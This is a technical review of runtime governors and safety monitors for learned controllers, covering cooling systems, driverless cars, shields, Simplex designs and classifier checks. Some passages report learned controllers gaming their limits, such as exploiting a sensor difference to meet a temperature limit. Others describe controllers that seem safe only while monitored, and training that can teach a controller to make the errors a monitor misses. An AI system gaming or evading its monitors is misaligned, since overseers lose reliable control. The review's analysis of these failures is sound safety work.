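In *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues worked out an input envelope for detecting stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Their data came from a small wing with vibration sensors, tested in a wind tunnel at 266 combinations of angle and airspeed. For each combination, the energy of a sensor's signal followed a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

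A new reading x is inside the envelope if it meets two conditions. First, it must resemble the data, which means that μ − zσ < x < μ + zσ for at least one tested combination. Second, its class must be clear, which means that the probability of stall given x is at least τ or at most 1 − τ. By Bayes' rule, assuming that all tested combinations are equally likely, this probability is the sum of the probability densities at x for the combinations that stall, divided by the sum for all combinations. If neither class reaches τ, the output is "uncertain".

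The designers choose z and τ. A larger z admits stranger readings, and a larger τ demands more certainty. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues chose the values that gave the best balance between accepting readings and misclassifying them:

| Airspeed | Readings inside the envelope | Readings inside it and misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 99.5% | 0.13% |
| 20 m/s | 93.8% | 0.88% |
| Unknown | 73.6% | 3.3% |

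The envelope works much less well when the airspeed is unknown, because a signal energy of 1 probably means a stall at 6 m/s but no stall at 20 m/s. A second vibration sensor made up for some of the missing information, cutting the misclassified share to 1.0 percent and raising the correctly classified share from 70 to 79 percent.

These percentages describe the fitted distributions, not new flights. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues also used Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify their definitions and to generate a monitor that checks the resemblance condition but not the certainty condition. The proofs are about the model, so if ice changed how the wing vibrated, the classifications could be wrong even though the theorems would still be true. The method also needs one or two readings with well-behaved distributions, which a camera image with millions of pixel values does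 not provide.

### Operator-set limits in data-centre cooling

A well-known example outside vehicles is Google's data centre cooling, where people set limits on a learned system. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the early work, in which neural networks recommended settings and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that by then the system was controlling the cooling directly.

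Every five minutes, the software took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded actions with low-confidence predictions. It checked the best remaining action against limits the operators had set. The action then went from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again against its own limits. If the learned controller broke a limit, or an operator chose to leave AI mode, conventional rules took over. The local check is the part most like a governor, because it is separate from the learned controller.

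Gamble and Gao kept the permitted range narrow and accepted that they would give up some energy savings. Even so, the improvement over past performance rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent after nine months. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Researchers have since disputed parts of this history. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40 percent figure because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible. It contrasts that figure with a well-documented 17.9 percent cost reduction at Google from a more conventional method, model-predictive control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) because there is no public primary source. These disputes do not affect the design of the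 limits, which would work the same way around any controller.

Luo and colleagues then tested a similar algorithm in commercial buildings. In three-month trials, it used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other than Trane's rule-based controller. To enforce the limits on sensor readings, the software used ten neural networks to predict the effects of up to 100,000 candidate actions. It rejected any action whose predicted result came too close to a limit, and left a wider margin where the networks disagreed. This check on the learned controller was itself learned, and the same networks also chose the action, so one bad model could make both fail. The building's management system had separate safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment.

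*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of a learned controller in a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. Over 2,000 hours, the controller made cooling 14 to 21 percent more efficient without breaking a temperature limit. It had learned to avoid high temperatures from penalties in its training, so the result is evidence more about the controller than about any barrier around it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes another system that corrected unsafe actions after the controller had chosen them. Combining this correction with training on examples led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did.

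### How envelopes go wrong

Designers can make an envelope so tight that the system cannot work. In trials by Luo and colleagues, sometimes no candidate action satisfied every limit, and control went back to the old rules. The building managers had chosen some of the limits themselves, and certain combinations conflicted. Schneider's analysis helps explain how this happens. Monitors that work together enforce all of their rules at once. Adding a restriction never causes a breach of the existing rules, even if the governor ends up forbidding everything, so it is tempting to keep adding more.

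The team found other overly strict limits by comparing the learned controller with the old one, which several times took sensible actions that the learned controller was not allowed to take. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. The managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but nobody had ever asked them to list every unacceptable one in advance.

An envelope that is too loose is harder to notice, because the system runs smoothly until something goes wrong. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues give the example of z = 9 with τ = 0.5001, which would admit extremely unusual readings and accept a classification barely better than chance. They advise against a τ below 0.65 or a z above 3. Overestimating the car's braking also makes the envelope too loose. If the governor assumes 6 m/s² and the wet road allows only 3, a car travelling at the 24 m/s limit will hit an obstacle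 60 metres away at 17 m/s.

Designers can also set a limit on something the governor cannot measure. One cooling limit required the water in a shared pipe to stay at or below 45°F. At times, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. The learned controller used this difference, setting the chiller to 47°F so that the pipe sensor would read 45°F. This met the limit, because the limit referred to the pipe sensor. But if the pipe sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been 2°F too warm even though every reading was inside the envelope. Luo and colleagues also found sensors stuck on one value and sensors that used different units from the limits.

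Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the designers' model of the environment and the real world. Designers can allow for part of it with a margin. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, they can enter 58 metres in the stopping rule instead of 60, which lowers the top speed only from 24 to 23.6 m/s. Allowing for uncertain tyre grip lowers the top speed more, because the car cannot measure grip directly until it brakes. A governor that always assumed a braking deceleration of 3 m/s² would hold the car to 17.5 m/s even on a dry road.

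## Choosing how the governor intervenes

Once designers have set a limit, they must decide what the governor does when the learned component's output breaches it. The governor can drop the output, replace it with a permitted one, change it just enough to comply, or hand control to a simpler controller. A governor that detects every breach can still fail to prevent harm if it responds wrongly.

Suppose the driverless car is travelling at 24 m/s with 60 metres of clear view. That is the highest speed the stopping rule allows with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². The governor checks ten times a second, so 0.1 seconds of the delay is the wait for the next check, and the other 0.4 covers the sensor and the brakes. The car's planner, a neural network, outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². The governor sits between the planner and the actuators.

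The table shows what happens if a stationary lorry is 60 metres ahead and the planner keeps commanding acceleration. If the governor passes the command, at the next check the car will be moving at 24.2 m/s with 57.6 metres of clear road left. Stopping from that speed takes 0.4 × 24.2 + 24.2²/12 = 58.5 metres, so the command breaches the limit. Holding the speed at 24 m/s also leaves 57.6 metres, but the car then needs exactly 57.6 metres to stop, which is just allowed.

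| Intervention | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the message; actuators repeat the last command, "accelerate" | Accelerates | Hits the lorry at 28.6 m/s |
| Drop the message; actuators repeat the last command, "hold speed" | Holds 24 m/s | Hits the lorry at 24 m/s |
| Drop the message; actuators brake when a message is missing | Brakes hard | Stops, if they react within 0.1 seconds |
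| Replace the command with "hold speed", or reduce it to the nearest permitted value | Holds speed until the next check, then brakes hard | Stops with nothing to spare |
| Hand control to a braking controller | Brakes hard at once | Stops with 2.4 metres to spare |

### Dropping the message

A governor that drops messages follows three steps:

1. Intercept every message from the learned component before any other component receives it.
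2. Check the message against the limits.
3. Forward the message if it complies. Otherwise, discard it and report the breach.

ROSMonitoring, one of the tools Luckcuck suggests, can work this way. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that designers list the channels to monitor in a configuration file. The tool then generates a monitor and reroutes those channels through it. The monitor sends each message to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against formal rules and returns a verdict. The monitor drops messages only in filtering mode, while in logging mode it just warns of a breach.

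Dropping a message requires no model of the car, but the car must remain safe when a message is missing. If the actuators repeat the last command they received, and that command was to accelerate, the car keeps accelerating. A governor that can only drop messages cannot command the car to brake, so the method works here only if the actuators brake when a message is missing.

Dropping a label can be just as dangerous. Suppose a governor between the classifier and the planner drops every label with a confidence below 0.9, and the classifier correctly outputs "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.8. If the planner treats an object without a label as absent, it will plan as if the pedestrian weren't there. It would be safer to forward "unknown object ahead" and have the planner slow down for it.

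A monitor can also halt a system by holding messages back. ROSMonitoring 2.0 can sort messages from several channels in the order components published them. It stores messages until every channel has at least one waiting, then releases the oldest. If engineers filter the classifier's labels and also sort them together with the planner's commands, the monitor holds the first label until a command arrives. The planner cannot issue a command without a label, so both wait forever. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues warn designers not to sort a filtered channel together with one that depends on it.

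Discarding forbidden messages is not enough to govern long-running tasks. In ROS 2, the newer version of the Robot Operating System, one component can ask another to perform an "action", such as driving to a point. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, point out that if a monitor simply discards the request, the component that sent it keeps waiting for an answer. If the monitor discards a progress report, the robot carries on with the task. Their extension of ROSMonitoring therefore answers a forbidden request with a rejection, and cancels a task that the robot has already accepted.

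The monitor was tested on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. One rule forbade opening the gripper while the robot was driving. Without the monitor, a request to open the gripper two metres into a five-metre trip made the robot drop the box it was carrying. With the monitor, the gripper stayed closed and the robot drove on to its destination. The monitor also rejected a request to move the arm while driving. Both scenarios were scripted, and the tests did not search for every possible violation.

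The checks also take time. In a benchmark of very short tasks, with an oracle that approved everything, monitoring typically added between 5 and 17 milliseconds per task, and the median run took 6.5 times as long. At 24 m/s, the car travels 0.4 metres in 17 milliseconds, which designers could allow for in the stopping rule. But all of a monitor's checks go through one connection, one at a time. The benchmark never ran two tasks at once, so it does not show how long the queue might become on a busy robot.

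### Replacing the action with a permitted one

A shield is a governor that a computer generates from a safety rule, and it replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat control as a game in which the environment makes a move and the system responds. The system wins if it never enters a forbidden state. In outline, the method is:

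1. List the states that the rule forbids, such as every state in which the car has hit something.
2. Add any state from which the environment can force the system into a forbidden state, whatever the system does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing more.
4. In operation, pass an action only if it is certain to keep the system out of all these states. Otherwise, substitute an action that does.

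The computer completes the first three steps in advance, and the states that remain form a controlled invariant set. Suppose a toy car can change its speed by one each turn, then moves as many squares as its new speed. At speed 3 with two clear squares ahead, it can slow to 2 and move two squares safely. But that leaves it at speed 2 with no clear squares, so it will crash on the next turn whatever it does. The method removes this state on its first pass and the speed-3 state that led to it on its second.

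A shield can be placed before the learned component, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it corrects the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Suppose the example car can brake hard, brake gently, hold its speed or accelerate, and only accelerating is unsafe. A shield before the planner would remove "accelerate" from the list. For a shield after the planner, the designers would have to choose which of the other three actions to substitute. Holding speed interferes least, but unless more clear road comes into view, it leaves only hard braking permitted at the next check.

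A substitute action can be relied on to avoid only the hazards that the governor's rules cover. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a shield that enforces "never collide" by replacing an unsafe action with "turn right". If no rule covers the edge of the road, a car with that shield could avoid a collision by driving into a ditch.

Designers also need a model of the environment. It can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. It must also be finite, so designers have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into steps. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) covers methods for continuous actions separately.

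WiseML, another tool Luckcuck suggests, relies on rules that designers write by hand. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, provides four patterns for these rules: a condition must never hold, must always hold, must come before another, or must eventually lead to another. Each rule has its own monitor, which a "meta-monitor" switches on only when the rule applies. If an action would break a rule, WiseML blocks it or substitutes a safe one. WiseML does not solve a game in advance, so the designers themselves must write rules that stop a dangerous course of action early enough.

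Mallozzi and colleagues tested WiseML in 150 randomly generated grid worlds, running each one ten times with WiseML and ten times without. WiseML blocked every violation, but the simulations were simple and it was active only while the agents were learning.

### Changing the action as little as possible

When commands can take any value within a range, the governor can look for the permitted command closest to the one it received. With a control barrier function, it does so by solving a small optimisation problem at each check:

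minimise (u − p)²

subject to m(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × m(now).

Here p is the planner's command and u is the command the car carries out, which must be within the car's physical limits. The margin m is the length of clear road minus the distance the car needs to stop once the governor orders it to brake. The designers choose γ, a number between 0 and 1 that limits how much of the margin the car may use up between checks. If p meets the condition, the solution is u = p and the governor changes nothing.

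The example car has a margin of 60 − 57.6 = 2.4 metres. With γ = 1, it may use up all of this before the next check, and the solution is u = 0, so the car holds its speed. A smaller γ makes the governor intervene earlier and more gently. For example, with 72 metres of clear view, the margin is 14.4 metres. If γ is 0.2, at least 11.5 metres must remain at the next check, so the governor reduces the acceleration from 2 to about 1.1 m/s².

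A reference governor applies the same principle to a target. Many machines have a conventional controller that follows a target, as cruise control follows a set speed. If the current target is r and the planner wants to change it to s, the reference governor sets

new target = r + κ × (s − r),

with the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the predicted motion stays within the limits. Suppose the planner wants 30 m/s. With 60 metres of clear view, κ is 0 and the target stays at 24 m/s. If the view lengthens to 80 metres, the stopping rule allows 28.1 m/s, so κ is about 0.69.

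Both methods need a model that predicts how the system will move, and both must solve an optimisation in time for the next command. The optimisation may also have no solution. If a lorry pulls out and leaves only 50 metres of clear road, no command can keep the car's margin above zero. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single step with no solution, or with a poor numerical one, can make the method unsafe. Designers therefore have to specify a default command, such as full braking, for steps with no solution. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that one version has no formal guarantee because it estimates its constraint from data.

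### Handing control to a simpler controller

Instead of correcting individual commands, a governor can disconnect the learned controller. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed this design, the Simplex architecture, in 1994 so that engineers could safely test new controllers on critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. At each time step, the decision module does the following:

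1. Read the state of the system and the learned controller's command.
2. Predict the next state if the system carries out the command.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from there, carry out the command.
4. If not, give control to the fallback.

The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it is certain to succeed. For a small rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as possible, Phan and colleagues define this region as every state from which the rover can stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle. The decision module can simulate one step to predict the next state or, if the motion is uncertain, compute every state the system might reach. A simpler option is to shrink the region by the most the state could change in one step and switch to the fallback whenever the system is outside the smaller region.

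*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier certificate, a formula that proves a system stays out of its unsafe states, to derive conditions for switching that take little computing power. In a simulated microgrid (a small local electricity network), the fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

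The designers need a proven fallback, reliable measurements of the system's state, and a model that is accurate for at least one step. Perception Simplex, a later design, applies the same pattern to obstacle detection.

In the example, the decision module hands control to a fallback controller that brakes the car. In the original Simplex design, the fallback then keeps control until a person re-enables the other controller. A single bad command would therefore stop the car in the road, even if the view cleared a moment later.

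### Handing control back

Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to return control to the learned controller automatically. They propose two possible conditions for returning control, both intended to prevent rapid switching back and forth. The governor can simulate the learned controller for several steps and reconnect it only if it would not trigger another switch, or it can wait until the system is well inside the recoverable region.

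The simulated rover used the distance rule. It could brake within 0.2 metres from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. The designers added a 0.2-metre safety distance and another 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between the sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore took over when an obstacle was about 0.41 metres away. It returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

If the example car's top speed were 24 m/s, the same rule would reconnect the planner at 72 metres of clear road, which is the 60 metres the car needs to stop plus 12 metres for five more checks. A badly chosen condition for reconnecting would make the ride jerky but not unsafe, because the governor still checks every command.

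Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in control. The network continues to output commands, but the rover does not carry them out. The software simulates each command, applies a large penalty if it would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region, and updates the network.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues tested the network without its governor from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less than these updates.

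Retraining the network in operation changes the controller after engineers have tested it, so their results may no longer apply. The governor's guarantee still holds because it does not depend on the network.

### Checking a fallback that nobody has proved safe

Proving that a fallback is safe can itself be very difficult for a complicated machine. In Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by checking each backup plan before the system relies on it. At each time step:

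1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified fallback controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends with one the system can safely repeat forever, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
4. The system carries out the first command in the stored plan and deletes it from the plan.

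In the example, the car's stored plan from the previous check is to brake to a halt. The new plan is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a halt. The simulation shows that this takes 60.9 metres, so the decision module rejects it and the car starts to brake.

If the first stored plan is safe and the checks are correct, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output. A decision module that rejected every plan would also keep the system safe, but it would be useless. So Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the other two components never miss a safe plan.

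One test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that experts had analysed mostly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the fallback alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

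With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the original system diverted them much further than necessary. It kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex.

The guarantee depends on the model the decision module uses for its simulations. These tests were all simulated, so they could not reveal a mismatch between the model and a real aircraft. The module can allow for some uncertainty by computing every position the machines might reach. This took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven simulated robots.

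### A pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on two physical machines. In each, a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines) runs two domains on a single chip. The "rich" domain runs the neural network on an ordinary version of Linux. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and the fallback, reads the sensors they need, and is the only one that can command the motors. This design applies Luckcuck's rule of keeping machine learning away from actuation. It should also keep the governor working if the rich domain crashes, runs late or is attacked.

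The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motorised horizontal arm. The controller has to keep moving the arm to hold the rod upright. The fallback is a simple linear controller, and the team calculated a region of states from which it can recover. The monitor computes an instability index, xᵀPx, where x contains the two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix P describes the shape of the region. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index has fallen to 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

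When the experimenters gave the pendulum a strong push, the neural network drove it towards instability. The fallback took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange between the two domains, including the network's calculation, took 3.976 milliseconds. The controller runs every 4 milliseconds, so the margin was only 24 microseconds.

The pendulum's monitor should predict one step ahead, because one bad command could in theory carry the rod past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because of the tight timing. They argue that the calculated region of recoverable states is much smaller than the true one, and they never saw the problem in their experiments.

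The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor course about 20 metres long with two turns. Its lidar measured distances ahead and to each side ten times a second. The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s when there was an obstacle in the outer zone and to 1 m/s when there was one in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person allowed the network to resume. The rover therefore combines two methods of intervention, since the speed limits change the network's command as little as possible, while the stop takes control away from the network.

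To check the zones, Nesti and colleagues had the rover drive towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also imitated an attack by doubling the network's output, which raised its maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and the speed limits took effect in the bends, but it finished the course without an emergency stop. They recorded no misses or false alarms but give no failure rate, so the results show that the mechanism can work, not how reliable it is.

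The simulated attack used a speed multiplier that the team had built into the software for the test, so it tested the speed limits but not the isolation between the two domains. The neural network and the monitor also used the same lidar distances, so a single lidar fault could defeat both. Three of the seven authors hold positions at Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor, and own shares in it.

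### Training under a governor

A governor can protect a machine while its controller learns by trial and error, but it also affects what the controller learns. Phan and colleagues studied this effect with a simulated inverted pendulum. They trained controllers with two standard learning algorithms, for a million time steps each, and compared two ways of handling unrecoverable actions.

With the replacement method, the governor substituted the fallback's action, and the algorithm learned from the substitute. With the penalty method, the algorithm learned from the original action together with a large penalty, and the fallback then brought the attempt to a safe end. Phan and colleagues tested the finished controllers from 1,000 starting positions, with no governor to correct them:

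| Training method | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Average length of run, out of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 of 1,000 | About 15 |
| Penalty | 0 of 1,000 | 500 |

Both algorithms showed the same pattern. Replacing the bad actions with random recoverable actions, instead of the fallback's actions, also produced controllers that failed in every run.

This probably happened because the replacement method removed the controller's mistakes from its training data, so the controller never learned to avoid them. A controller trained this way may appear competent while its governor is working, then fail almost immediately if someone switches the governor off for maintenance. The experiment covered only one small system, but it is a reason not to treat good performance under a governor as evidence that the controller is safe.

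WiseML combines the two approaches by blocking a forbidden action and penalising the agent for attempting it. Mallozzi and colleagues found that agents learned up to 55 percent faster with WiseML. Their results cover only the training period, so they do not show whether the agents came to depend on the tool.

Penalties train the controller to avoid setting off the monitor, which prevents harm only if the monitor measures the right thing. In the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, the learned controller met a temperature limit by using a difference between two sensors. A controller trained against a flawed monitor could similarly learn to make the errors that the monitor misses.

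A drop in the number of interventions after retraining could mean either that the controller has become safer or that the monitor is missing more of the controller's errors. To find out which, engineers can record the controller's commands before the governor changes them. They can also run the controller in a simulator without the governor and measure harm directly, for example by counting collisions.

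## Checking a classifier's output when the right answer is unknown

A governor can check a speed against a limit, but it has no correct label to check a classifier's output against, so it has to rely on indirect signals such as the confidence score. These signals are least useful when the classifier gives the same wrong label with high confidence in one picture after another.

### Refusing outputs instead of correcting them

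Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues (2024), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, study classifiers combined with a check that can withhold their output. The check never makes the classifier more accurate. It only sorts the outputs into four groups:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output passed | Useful output | Miss |
| Output refused | False alarm | Error caught |

To judge a check, designers need to know both the share of errors it catches and the share of its refusals where the output was wrong. The first figure is not enough, because a check that refuses every output catches every error but is useless.

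Zoppi and colleagues tested eight versions of such checks on three datasets of machine or network readings and three of images. To simulate unexpected inputs, they left some kinds of attack or fault out of the training data for the readings, and rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30 percent of the test images. The table shows some of the results for two datasets, one of attacks on a computer network and one of air and oil leaks in a control system. Logistic regression is a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, while random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees.

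| Data and classifier | Check | Wrong without check | Wrong and passed | Refused | Refusals justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, logistic regression | Confidence above 0.8 | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 37% |
| Network, random forest | Confidence above 0.8 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 24% |
| Network, random forest | Tuned confidence threshold | 12.3% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 87% |
| Network, random forest | Unfamiliar input | 12.3% | 2.4% | 23.1% | 43% |
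| Leaks, XGBoost | Confidence above 0.8 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.01% | 17% |
| Leaks, XGBoost | Tuned confidence threshold | 12.6% | 11.4% | 12.8% | 9% |
| Leaks, XGBoost | Unfamiliar input | 12.6% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 99% |

Zoppi and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and the best check differed from one dataset to the next.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest check is to refuse any label whose confidence is below a threshold. It takes almost no computing time, but it depends on what the confidence score means. An image classifier typically calculates a raw score for each label, then converts the scores with a formula called softmax:

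confidence in a label = e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all labels).

Suppose the scores for "empty road", "pedestrian" and "bicycle" are 4, 1 and 0. The confidence in "empty road" is then e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.94. A network whose scores were all twice as large would give a confidence of 0.997 for the same picture, without any more evidence about the road. The three confidences must add up to 1, so even a picture of a fallen tree has all its confidence divided among these labels.

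The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax only rescales the scores and often produces overconfident predictions. A threshold on the softmax output can catch an error when two labels score almost equally, but it lets confident errors through.

The results from Zoppi and colleagues also show why designers should not just pick a round number for the confidence threshold. On the network data, a threshold of 0.8 refused 62 percent of the outputs from logistic regression and almost none from the random forest. The tuned version uses labelled data held out of training to set the threshold so that about 15 percent of the outputs fall below it. This worked well for the random forest on the network data but barely helped XGBoost on the leak data, because most of the wrong outputs there had high confidence.

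One better way to estimate uncertainty is to classify the same picture several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measure how much the results vary. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that practical versions of such methods are still either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

A single threshold for every label also ignores the consequences of being wrong. Let p be the chance that a pedestrian is ahead, M the harm from not slowing for one, and B the harm from slowing needlessly. The car should slow down when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

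p > B / (B + M).

If M is 1,000 times B, the car should slow down whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above about 0.1 percent. In the softmax example, the confidence in "pedestrian" was 0.05, so the governor should refuse "empty road", even though that label's confidence of 0.94 would pass a threshold of 0.9. This calculation is valid only if a pedestrian is present in about 5 percent of the cases where the "pedestrian" score is 0.05. Designers have to check this against labelled data.

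### Agreement over time

A governor can also compare the labels from successive pictures. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that detects flicker, on the principle that an object should not keep appearing and disappearing. Alternatively, the governor can accept a label only after it has appeared in, say, five pictures in a row.

Checking that a classifier gives the same answer for several successive pictures catches brief errors, such as one caused by a flash of glare. If each picture had an independent 1 percent chance of a given error, that error would occur in five particular pictures in a row only once in ten billion times. But the errors are not independent, because successive pictures show nearly the same scene in the same light. If the classifier overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, so agreement between the pictures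 adds little evidence that its answer is right.

Waiting for another picture also uses up distance, since a car moving at 19 m/s and taking ten pictures a second travels 1.9 metres between pictures. It therefore makes sense to act on "pedestrian" at once and require successive pictures to agree only for reassuring labels such as "empty road".

Luckcuck proposes that if a classifier's label has not settled within a given time, the governor should make the car slow down and prepare to stop. His example is a classifier that reliably recognises pedestrians and bicycles separately but has never been trained on a person pushing a bicycle across the road, so its label switches between the two. This situation is very close to the crash in Tempe, so the rule could be tried on the labels recorded there.

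Luckcuck does not say how long the time limit should be or what counts as settled. Suppose the limit is one second from the first detection, and a label has settled once it has stayed the same for half a second. The NTSB report puts the first detection 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. At about 19 m/s, it would have had 107 − 19 = 88 metres left when the limit expired. To stop within that distance, it would have needed a steady deceleration of

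19² / (2 × 88) = 2.1 m/s².

If the brakes take half a second to act, the figure rises to 2.3 m/s², still only a third of the maximum that Uber's software allowed.

The first label, "vehicle", lasted 0.4 seconds. It then changed to "other", which lasted a full second and was still in place when the limit expired. Whether the rule would have triggered at that moment depends on whether "other" counts as a result. If it does, the label had settled and the car would have driven on.

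The designers could also restart the clock whenever a settled label changes. The label changed back to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, and about 0.4 seconds later it began alternating between "vehicle" and "other". If neither label then lasted half a second, the new limit would have expired 3.2 seconds before impact.

| Treatment of "other" | Rule triggers | Distance left | Braking needed, with half a second's delay |
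|---|---|---|---|
| Not a settled label | 4.6 s before impact | 88 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| Settled, but a change restarts the clock | 3.2 s before impact | 61 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| Settled, and the rule applies once per object | Never | – | – |

"Other" means that the software has detected something but cannot identify it, so a governor should treat that classification as unsettled however long it lasts.

The instruction to slow down also needs to specify how hard to brake. If the car had braked at only 1 m/s² from 88 metres away, it would have reached the crossing point about 0.8 seconds later than it did, still travelling at almost 14 m/s (49 km/h).

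Designers must also decide when to release the brakes. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle", long enough to count as settled. For almost all of that time, the software wrongly predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane. A governor that let the car speed up again once the label settled could therefore have done so while the predicted path was still wrong. A safer rule would keep the car slow until measurements showed that the object was clear of the car's path.

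The rule also does nothing if the classifier never detects the object, because the clock never starts.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A governor can check whether the picture resembles the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on the same pictures as the classifier. It should rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the governor rejects the label when the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original. Other methods compare the activity inside the classifier's network with the activity the training pictures produced.

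An image can be unfamiliar to a classifier in several ways. It can show an object the classifier has no label for, as in Ferreira and colleagues' example of a dog crossing the road. Fog or a faulty camera can change the whole image. An object that has a label can also look unusual, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when all the training images were taken in summer. Simple image statistics can reveal bad weather or a broken sensor, but they are poor at detecting new types of object.

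However, a classifier can label unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones incorrectly. Suppose it processes 1,000 pictures, 100 of them foggy and the rest clear, and mislabels 20 of the foggy pictures and 18 of the clear ones. A perfect fog detector would get full marks on a benchmark that measured only whether it recognised fog. But by rejecting all 100 foggy pictures, it would catch only 20 of the 38 errors, and it would also reject 80 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

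Like Guérin and three co-authors in 2023, Ferreira and colleagues argue in their survey that researchers should judge monitors by whether they detect the classifier's actual errors, partly because there is no clear definition of an unfamiliar input. They also report that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs produced many misses and false alarms in an earlier benchmark that judged them this way.

The approach works when the classifier's errors and the unfamiliar inputs are nearly the same cases, as they were in the leak data from Zoppi and colleagues. The oil-leak fault, which they had left out of the training data, made up about 12 percent of the test data, and XGBoost was wrong about 12.6 percent of the time. A check for unfamiliar inputs therefore caught the errors too. The result may be optimistic, because the check was a decision tree, which has to learn from examples of both familiar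 and unfamiliar data, and there are no examples of a fault that nobody has foreseen.

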